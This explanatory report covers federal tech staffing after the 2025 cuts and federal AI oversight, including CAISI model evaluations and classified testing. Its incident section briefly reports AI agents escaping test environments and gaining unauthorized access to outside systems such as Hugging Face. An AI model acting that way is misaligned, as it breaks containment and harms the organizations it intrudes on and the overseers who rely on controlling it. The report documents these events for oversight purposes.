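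Callers who stayed on the line waited about 51 minutes in October 2024 and 64.5 minutes in June 2025, according to the audit and Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). The agency's main measure, the average speed of answer, was about 13 minutes in both months, but it counts callers who immediately accept a callback as having waited zero minutes. The steady average is therefore weak evidence that automation made up for the loss of roughly 600 people. Service might have been worse still without the chatbot, because a new law that affected 3.2 million beneficiaries had brought in many more calls.

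In July the Social Security Administration began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the phones, and the average speed of answer fell to 7.5 minutes that month. Its press release, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), celebrated the year's results. The inspector general's auditors confirmed the improvement but credited staff reassignments as well as the new phone system. They did not examine how the field offices coped without those employees.

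The reported number of automated calls may also be too high. Until April 2025 the agency counted each automated response, so it could count one call several times. In September 2025 automation handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls, according to AARP. That was far below the year's monthly average for automated calls, though total call volume had also fallen since the spring.

It is also unclear how many of these callers got the help they needed. Of the callers who spoke to an employee and answered a survey, 87 percent said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. The agency does not offer that survey to people who deal only with the automated system. Between May and September, nearly 4 million people hung up on that system before getting help. KFF Health News found complaints about the bot on Social Security's Facebook page and reported worries that hastily introduced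 AI was replacing experienced employees.

Social Security's Medicare claims could provide a better test. By mid-2026 the agency had processed more than 340,000 of them automatically from application to decision, although it may have used conventional automation rather than AI. Each claim has a correct outcome under the rules, so auditors could compare the error rate in a sample of these claims with the rate for claims handled by employees.

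## What hiring records show about the freeze and the rebuilding

No agency has shown that AI can do the jobs that technologists left in 2025, so replacing them still requires hiring. The administration restricted most civilian hiring throughout 2025 and didn't launch Tech Force, its main recruiting program for technologists, until December. By November 2026 Tech Force had about 500 early-career engineers at work, compared with a net loss of 17,228 technical specialists in 2025.

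### From a freeze to approval committees

Trump's hiring freeze of January 20, 2025, stopped agencies from filling vacant civilian posts or creating new ones, except in immigration enforcement, national security and public safety. It also barred them from hiring contractors to get around the freeze. The memorandum in the Federal Register gave the White House budget office 90 days to produce a plan for a smaller workforce. The freeze was supposed to end then, except at the IRS, where the Treasury secretary would decide when to lift it.

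Trump extended the freeze in April with the White House's *Extension of Hiring Freeze* (2025) and again in July with its *Ensuring Accountability and Prioritizing Public Safety in Federal Hiring* (2025). The July memorandum made exceptions easier. A department's secretary, its chief of staff or another presidential appointee could approve a hire in writing, and the department could go ahead one business day after sending OPM a copy. A post the secretary cared about could be approved almost at once, but a database administrator's job in a field office had to wait until one of these officials took an interest.

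The February limit of one hire for every four departures exempted public safety, immigration enforcement and law enforcement, but not technology, according to the text on govinfo, the government's document archive.

On October 15, 2025, Trump replaced the freeze with controls that have no end date. The White House's *Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring* (2025) requires each agency to have a Strategic Hiring Committee approve every vacancy before it is filled, and to write an annual staffing plan with OPM and the budget office. Department heads can still approve a hire themselves. In *Guidance on Executive Order 14356, Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring*, Vought and Kupor (2025) recommended committees of five to nine people, most of them political appointees. They told the committees to use their own judgment and not "routinely defer" to others' recommendations.

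The one-for-four limit applied to each agency until it submitted its first staffing plan, due on December 1. Agencies could count only departures since the fiscal year began on October 1. Most people who took deferred resignation had left the payroll on September 30, so agencies could not use those departures to justify new hires. An agency could ask OPM to count cuts in contractors instead, as long as it did not replace them with other contractors. This gave agencies that wanted engineers a reason to drop contractors, some of whom may have been covering for the staff who had left.

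Government Executive said the October order in effect extended the freeze indefinitely and created new opportunities to politicize the workforce. Kupor said in an OPM press release (2025) that agencies would now staff for "mission need, not bureaucratic habit." The controls seem to have been looser than a freeze, since Haddad found that agencies hired only about a quarter fewer permanent staff than usual from January to August 2026. The hiring figures don't show whether political appointees on the committees turned down people or posts for political reasons.

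### The Merit Hiring Plan

In May 2025, OPM and the White House Domestic Policy Council issued the Merit Hiring Plan, which changed how agencies choose among applicants. Government Executive's *OPM ‘merit’ hiring plan includes bipartisan reforms, politicized new test* (2025) fairly describes the plan as combining bipartisan reforms with a politicized new test.

The plan's biggest change was to tell agencies to test applicants' skills instead of relying on self-ratings, which reformers in both parties had wanted for years. Federal applicants had often rated their own skills on a questionnaire, which rewarded people who called themselves experts. Congress had already required skills testing in the Chance to Compete Act, which became law in December 2024. OPM's *Guidance on Use of Hiring Assessments when Utilizing Direct Hire Authority* (2026) applies the same rule to direct hiring, the faster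 route that agencies used for many of the AI talent surge's recruits.

Several other parts of the plan continued earlier work. FedScoop pointed out that the Biden White House had also tried to drop unnecessary degree requirements and recruit more people with scientific and technical training. A law that took effect in 2016 already allowed agencies to share lists of qualified candidates. OPM's *Merit Hiring Plan Resources* page includes the agency's April 2024 guidance on the skills needed for AI work, issued during the talent surge.

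The plan also limited résumés to two pages, set a target of 80 days to hire someone, gave agency leaders a larger role in choosing candidates, and required agencies to stop collecting demographic data on their workforces. Its most disputed part was a set of four essay questions, including one on how applicants would advance the president's policies.

### One application, step by step

A data scientist might apply in early 2026 to help the Agriculture Department find fraud in crop insurance claims, a job previously held by someone who took deferred resignation.

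1. **Approval of the vacancy.** The manager has to get the job into the department's staffing plan and past the hiring committee before advertising it. Departments may group requests by occupation. This saves paperwork if they need ten data scientists, but the first manager to ask may have to wait for the other nine. A similar job in national security would skip this step, though the department would have to agree with OPM on which jobs qualify.
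2. **Application.** A two-page résumé is quick to write and quick to read. The four essays can add up to 800 words, and she has to certify that she wrote them without AI or a consultant.
3. **Testing.** A skills test takes longer than a questionnaire, especially if the department's own data scientists have to help design or mark it and several of them have left. OPM has ready-made tests for 135 job series. Testing saves time later if it spares the manager from interviewing people who can't do the work and then starting again.
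4. **Ranking.** Veterans get extra points, and the manager generally needs a formal justification to pass over a veteran for a lower-ranked candidate who is not one.
5. **Selection.** After the interviews, the hiring committee reviews the data scientist's résumé, essays and interview notes, and must approve her before the department makes a tentative offer, according to OPM's *Guidance on Agency Leadership Involvement in Implementing the Merit Hiring Plan*. Political appointees have now considered the same job twice.
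6. **Onboarding.** She still has to pass a background check and get access to the department's systems. If this drags on, she may take another job.

If the manager picks someone else, the data scientist can stay on a shared list, called a certificate, and the Treasury could interview her without advertising a job or testing her again. This skips the slowest parts of steps 2 and 3 and probably saves the most time of anything in the process. It doesn't shorten the committee's reviews or the background check.

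Whichever department hires her then has to certify, at the end of her trial period, that it is keeping her.

### The dispute over the essays

One of the four questions asked applicants to explain how they would "advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities" in the job, and to name one or two of these that mattered to them. The question applied to most jobs at GS-5 or above on the main federal pay scale, which includes nearly all technical posts.

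OPM softened the essay requirement in June 2025. It told agencies to treat the answers like a cover letter, and not to score them or use them as an "ideological litmus test." Applicants could leave them blank without being disqualified. Government Executive's *OPM deemphasizes ‘favorite EO’ essay following legal challenge* (2025) called this a quiet retreat. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, an advocacy group that had filed a complaint with the Office of Special Counsel, said OPM had realized its original plan was illegal. An OPM spokeswoman replied that the questions "were never meant to serve as any sort of litmus test," according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Hiring Office Walks Back Essay Questions for New Hires*.

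In 2025, agencies could exempt positions from the questions at their discretion. In April 2026, OPM made the questions mandatory in outside recruiting for grades GS-5 to GS-15 and for senior professionals, but repeated that applicants need not answer them. Heckman reported that the questions would appear on nearly all applications.

Three unions sued in Boston, arguing among other things that the question compelled political speech. On September 11, 2026, Judge George O'Toole blocked OPM from requiring it while the case proceeds. He found that the unions were likely to succeed on their First Amendment claim, according to AFSCME (2026), one of the plaintiffs. By then more than 70,000 job postings had included the question, according to *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration’s Unlawful Loyalty Question for Federal Job Applicants* (Santizo, 2026), from Protect Democracy, which represents the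 unions. The judge found that he could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had (Wagner, 2026, *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications*).

Two weeks later OPM introduced a replacement, which Wagner (2026) describes in *Following court order, OPM replaces “favorite EO” question for jobseekers* as less about applicants' politics and more about their ability to follow instructions.

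OPM's best argument for the question was that answering was optional. But the hiring manager and agency leaders could read any answers, and since late 2025 a committee made up mostly of political appointees had been reviewing the same file. Applicants could not know how these reviewers would interpret a blank. It is unclear how many people abandoned an application because of the question, or whether any agency rejected someone over an answer.

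### Tech Force and the National Design Studio

The administration started building new technology teams before it relaxed the hiring rules. In August 2025 Trump created the National Design Studio, a White House team that redesigns government websites and services, and put Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia in charge. The White House was exempt from the freeze, so the studio could recruit designers while most agencies needed special permission to do so.

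OPM launched the much larger Tech Force in December 2025 to place 1,000 early-career technologists in agencies for two years, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). The State, Treasury, Defense, Interior and Agriculture departments were among the first to take part. OPM recruits and screens the candidates centrally, then offers them to agencies on shared lists called certificates. By about April 2026, it had put just over 700 people on three of these lists (The Jackpot's *OPM Is Floating Hundreds of Tech Force Candidates to Agencies*, a repost of a FedScoop story).

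| Date | Tech Force recruits at work |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | 10, with roughly 200 hired |
| June 2026 | About 60 |
| November 2026 | About 500 |
| Goal for the first class | 1,000 |

The figures come from FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). According to WTOP's *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year*, the first recruit started work in early May, nearly five months after the launch. That is well over 80 days, although it includes the time OPM took to set up the program. The May figures also show that recruits were getting stuck after being hired, since about 190 of the 200 people agencies had hired were not yet at work.

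Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that onboarding took too long even when Tech Force supplied the candidates. Pete Waterman, who runs GSA's program for approving the security of cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn in August that veterans' preference had made it hard to hire through Tech Force. GSA temporarily put him on leave after the post. Shared candidate lists don't solve either problem, because Congress wrote veterans' preference into law and agencies have to vet each new employee.

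Hiring has since sped up. Tech Force added nearly 90 people a month between June and mid-November, and at that pace it would reach 1,000 in about May 2027. Kupor said the program was "going really well," and an OPM spokesperson told FedScoop that agencies were "hungry for this talent."

Robles (2026) reports in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* that Kupor also plans tracks for individual departments. They would resemble NASA Force, which OPM and NASA launched in March 2026 to recruit for the space agency. The Pentagon's offshoot is called War Force.

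OPM has also tried to change ordinary hiring. In August 2026 it told agencies to center their staffing plans on technology recruiting, and set a government-wide goal that at least 33 percent of outside hires be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). OPM issued a recruitment plan for 2026 to 2028 in October, according to Federal News Network's *OPM issues new strategic plan for hiring at federal agencies* (2026). Hiring committees are supposed to follow the staffing plans, so a manager who wants a software engineer can now cite OPM's priorities when asking for the post.

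### How much of the loss hiring has replaced

Tech Force's 500 recruits equal 2.9 percent of the 2025 net loss of technical specialists, or about one recruit for every 34 specialists lost. With 1,000 people, it would offset less than 6 percent of that loss.

Two-year terms widen the gap. If all 500 Tech Force recruits serve their full terms, they will do 1,000 years of work in total, about as much as 17,228 people do in three weeks. Recruits may also leave soon after becoming useful, whereas a permanent engineer can spend years learning one payment system. To keep 1,000 recruits in place, OPM would have to find about 500 new people a year.

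The recruits are also junior. They can write code, test software and build websites, and many probably know current AI tools better than the people who left. But they are less prepared to choose between vendors' bids or take over a system written in COBOL, and they need experienced colleagues to teach them and check their work. At the IRS, junior employees were already covering for senior ones who had left.

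Tech Force is only a small part of technical hiring. Agencies hired about 2,290 technical specialists in 2025 despite the freeze, more than four times the number Tech Force had at work by November 2026.

About 10,800 technical specialists would leave federal agencies in an ordinary year. If agencies normally hire about as many as leave, and technical hiring is down by a quarter like hiring in general, a rough estimate is that they would hire 8,100 in 2026. That is many times the number Tech Force has placed, but about 2,700 too few to replace ordinary departures, let alone make up for the losses of 2025. The real number could be higher if agencies have prioritized technologists, as OPM told them to in August, or lower if they are struggling to recruit them.

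Across all occupations, agencies have also refilled only about 15 percent of the jobs that people left through deferred resignation. If the rate is the same for IT and telecommunications, they have refilled about 1,300 of the 8,910 jobs in that field.

Heller-Stein, the Treasury's head of shared services, told a November conference covered by Bracken that the department was recruiting IT staff directly but had also "leaned in very heavily" on Tech Force. The Treasury has lost nearly 2,200 IT managers, so even if it took every Tech Force recruit in the government, it would still be about 1,700 short of replacing them. Heller-Stein added that some young technologists had mixed feelings about AI and asked how the department would expect them to use it, but she knew of nobody who had turned down a job for that reason.

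Other agencies are rebuilding separately. CISA has chosen about 250 people, who are waiting for clearances, and the administration has asked Congress to fund 34 new positions at the AI testing center. These jobs are more specialized than most Tech Force placements, and a general pool of young engineers is unlikely to supply many threat hunters or experts on testing frontier models.

A bill introduced in the House in November would make it easier to keep the recruits. Newhouse (2026), in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*, reports that the bill's sponsor, James Walkinshaw, wants to "open the door" to longer service. Kupor has said he would be glad for Tech Force members to stay but would also help those who want to return to the private sector. Even if supporters have to reintroduce the bill in January, it could still help keep the first recruits, whose terms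 do not end until May 2028.

### OPM's case and the objections

OPM argues that the government was short of young technologists long before 2025, and figures from 2007 onward support this. Kupor told Federal News Network that many current employees will be eligible to retire in the next five to 15 years. Two-year terms suit people who would never apply for a 30-year career, and the Digital Service recruited good engineers on similar terms for a decade. Replacing some departing specialists with younger people could also bring in skills the government lacks, particularly in AI.

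This is a good argument for Tech Force but a weak defense of the freeze and firings that came before it. The freeze kept out young applicants for most of 2025, and the probationary firings fell on the newest employees. The number of federal employees under 30 dropped by about a fifth that year, a loss of roughly 42,000 people across all occupations. That is about 42 times the size of a full first Tech Force class.

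OPM also maintains that the cuts have not damaged recruiting, and it found more than 700 suitable candidates for Tech Force within about four months. But a well-publicized program can attract applicants even if less glamorous jobs, such as those at a help desk in Kansas City, cannot. In November 2026 Kupor and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy visited Texas Christian University to urge students to consider federal careers, at a time when young workers' interest in such careers was waning, according to *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest* (Newhouse, 2026). Students who remember the firings may reasonably wonder how secure a trial period is. Poor job security may deter them less from a two-year post than from a permanent one, so Tech Force could be easier to fill than other vacancies.

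Critics object that the administration is rebuilding teams it had just broken up. The National Design Studio does some of the same work as 18F's designers, whom GSA laid off five months before Trump created the studio. Tech Force resembles the US Digital Corps, except that the Digital Corps was designed to lead to permanent jobs. *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* (Newhouse, 2026) points out that student job sites and postings shared by several agencies were also Biden-era methods. The government has paid to recruit people for work that it already employed others to do, although the overlap is not complete. 18F helped agencies buy software as well as design it, and Tech Force is meant to be far bigger than the Digital Corps.

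Tech Force also raises concerns about conflicts of interest, because its partner technology companies can lend it experienced managers, who might then advise an agency that buys their employer's products. A federal criminal law bars employees from working on matters that affect their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job, unless they get a waiver. Agencies can enforce this only if they know what each manager owns and keep managers away from the relevant contracts, which is harder when a company, such as a large cloud provider, sells to almost every department. An early-career recruit who hopes to join a partner company after two years also has a reason not to criticize its software, and the law does not cover that conflict until the recruit and the company start discussing a job.

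## What published work shows about federal AI oversight

The main tasks of federal staff who oversee AI are testing frontier models, publishing the results, setting rules for agencies' own use of AI, and advising officials when something goes wrong. The AI testing center kept testing models under all three of its names, but it has published few of its results. In June 2026 the administration moved part of the work into classified tests and told the center to pause its public reports.

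### What the center has published

In 2024 the AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart jointly tested two American models before release and published the results. Since then the institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, has mostly published evaluations of Chinese models.

| Published | Subject | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AI Safety Institute and British institute |
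| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | AI Safety Institute and British institute |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek's models (China) | CAISI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (China) | CAISI |
| October 2026 | DualChem, a chemistry test for AI models | Scale AI, with CAISSI |

These reports probably cover a small part of the testing. *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share early AI models*, an unsigned news summary, gives a total of more than 40 completed assessments by May 2026. If that is right, most results were private even before the pause.

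Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test their models before and after release. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's priorities. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer.

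### How the center tested GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI finished testing it 22 days later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the method in enough detail for outsiders to repeat much of it.

The testers ran the model on their own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's online service. They reproduced two of the scores Z.ai had reported to check that they had set it up correctly. For comparison, they measured the abilities of American models without the extra safeguards that companies add, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

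| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Advanced high school mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

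The last two tests barely separate the models, because all four get nearly everything right. The programming test is more useful. CAISI wrote it and keeps the tasks private, so developers cannot train their models on them. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on this test.

CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from exam scoring. The method assumes that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI estimated every θ and δ from the results, then put the models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

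In its May evaluation, CAISI (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a type of task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

By this method, GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old, so the Chinese lag depends on the measure used.

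CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to build exploits in 10 tasks that had no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. CAISI checked how detailed those answers were but not whether they were correct, so the result doesn't show that they would help anyone make a weapon. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

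### The June 2026 order on advanced AI

Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that treats advanced AI mainly as a cybersecurity problem. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) cites the hacking abilities of new models as a risk. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the main roles to three parts of the government:

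- The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days, where AI companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of patches.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military and intelligence networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". It bases this on classified tests of their hacking abilities.
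- CISA was to issue directives on protecting civilian networks and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. It had lost a third of its staff by then.

The three also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for AI companies. A developer could ask whether its model was covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft had allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Trump ruled out using the order to require licensing or approval of new models.

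The order does not mention the AI testing center. The Commerce Department advises on the framework's design through NIST's director, but the NSA does not have to consult it about which models are covered. The classified tests deal only with hacking, so they do not replace the center's work on biological and chemical weapons.

### The halt in publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. The instruction came as concern grew that criminals or hostile states could misuse models such as Mythos. Some officials objected that the order assigned another group work that CAISI was already doing. A White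 House spokeswoman called Trump's AI agenda a "whole-of-government effort", but this did not explain the pause.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role but argued that public reports on DeepSeek's security flaws had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His office released the letter four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

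Congress asked about the missing reports again in August, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In November the White House still did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

The pause was not complete, since CAISI (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, three weeks after Budd's letter. Officials may have relaxed the pause or meant it to cover only American models. But the assessment includes hacking scores for three American models without their usual safeguards, the kind of information a security-minded official would probably withhold. The assessment was still the featured news item on the center's website in late November.

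The October chemistry test is weaker evidence that publishing had resumed, because it was released by Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, under a partnership that dates from February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the test has 600 questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered 67 percent. The models often identified a question's potential harmful use and answered it anyway. The research is useful, but Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, said it was up to the government to analyze the results and decide what to do.

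### The secret release framework

The White House says it finished the voluntary framework on August 1 but has not published it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the text, the names of participating companies and the legal basis, then sued four agencies on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). In a motion that month, Protect Democracy (2026) argued that the executive branch had claimed "new, undisclosed authority" over frontier models.

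*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government handed over 132 pages within two weeks, nearly all of them blacked out. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce key documents.

More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to release its secret AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In October, two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

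It is hard to tell how voluntary the framework is without the text. The order gives companies the right to stay out. But the Commerce Department had recently imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and Transformer reports that the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A company that saw this might not feel free to refuse.

### Rules for agencies' own use of AI

The White House budget office sets the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. In March 2024 it told agencies to test and monitor any AI that affected people's rights or safety, and to stop using systems that did not meet its requirements by December. The Trump administration replaced these rules in April 2025 but kept much of their structure. It gave agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, defined as systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant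 effects on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

The deadline for agencies to apply safeguards to high-impact AI systems passed in April 2026, and it is unclear how many agencies met it. Each agency decides which of its systems are high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive the safeguards. Agencies publish inventories of their AI systems, but these are self-reported. An auditor would need the test records to confirm that a system had been tested properly.

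The definition is also open to dispute. An agency could claim that a tool like the one DOGE built for Veterans Affairs was not high-impact because staff made the final decisions, even though canceling the maintenance of hospital ceiling lifts could injure patients.

Staff losses matter more for federal AI oversight than for frontier model testing, because every agency needs people who can check its systems. The testing center offers some help, such as supporting GSA in evaluating models for the USAi platform under an agreement listed by NIST.

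### Advice on incidents

Advice is less publicly documented than testing, and most of the evidence is from 2026. CAISI appears to have tested an Anthropic model shortly before the June export controls, but its results seem to have had little influence on what happened. Transformer found that CAISI had a similarly small role in the decisions on GPT-5.6.

In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later warned that its own models had left test environments and gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these incidents led 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, to form an AI safety caucus in November. The caucus plans to bring together developers, independent experts and officials to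 brief lawmakers after an incident.

It is unclear what, if anything, the testing center advised after the July incidents. The Treasury's clearinghouse coordinates patches, so it could help fix a software flaw that an escaped agent had used. Finding out why the agent escaped is outside that job and would take people who understand how the model works and have access to the company's records.

### Who judges the models now

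Responsibility for AI now extends well beyond the center. Three of its senior officials were due to move to the White House. According to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), Clayton, the director of national intelligence and AI czar since October, leads a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its report is therefore due around early February 2027. Trump has also asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks.

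AI companies do much of the safety testing themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests run by companies or their chosen vendors. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked for mandatory, independent audits and complained that companies had not been fully open about cases in which they lost control of unreleased models.

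The federation's argument leaves out Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests American models. Transformer reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that the institute found but none that CAISI found. CAISI last published hacking scores for American models in the GLM-5.2 assessment, where the newest American models were Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

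### The case for classified tests

Testing by the NSA may well be more rigorous. The agency knows how foreign hackers work and can presumably test models against flaws and networks that it could never disclose. Companies may show more to a tester that keeps their secrets, and the June order includes a promise to protect confidential information and intellectual property. Published tests also lose their value because developers train models on them, a problem Fenkell raised. The NSA does not have to replace the center, whose mission, according to NIST, is to lead "unclassified evaluations."

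The main objection to classified testing is that outsiders cannot check the tests for mistakes, which might then mislead the few officials who see the results. DeepSeek's own results suggested that its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the American frontier. CAISI's tests put the lag at eight months, and it published its scores and method, so readers could judge which estimate was better. CAISI also disclosed that safeguards were missing on the American models in its GLM-5.2 assessment, so readers can take that into account.

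Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the framework case, told Marcus that keeping the rules secret was "fertile ground for corruption" as well as for avoidable mistakes.

CAISI keeps the tasks in its programming test private but publishes the scores. The NSA could make a similar compromise for hacking by publishing a model's overall rating without revealing the flaws or networks used in the test. Attackers could still use the rating to choose a model, though they can already get much of that information from public hacking benchmarks.

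### Lost staff, policy or secrecy?

CAISI stopped publishing because officials told it to, not because it had lost staff. It produced a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 within about three weeks of the model's release, so it still had people who could test a model and write up the results.

Policy best explains the center's emphasis on Chinese models, which Lutnick made part of its mission in 2025. A staff shortage probably limits how many models the center can test and how deeply, which may help explain why companies credit the much larger British institute with more findings. But secrecy makes this comparison less reliable, because the center may have found vulnerabilities that the companies did not mention.

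A list of every assessment since 2024, with each model's country of origin and the start and end dates of testing, would help separate these causes without revealing any results. If staff losses were the main problem, the center would have completed fewer tests after the departures of early 2025, or taken longer over each. If it tested as many models as before but fewer American ones, that would suggest policy was the cause. If it ran as many tests but published fewer reports, that would suggest secrecy. The officials' written instructions to CAISI in June would show whether the officials meant to protect dangerous information, avoid duplicating the NSA's work or control what the public heard about American models.
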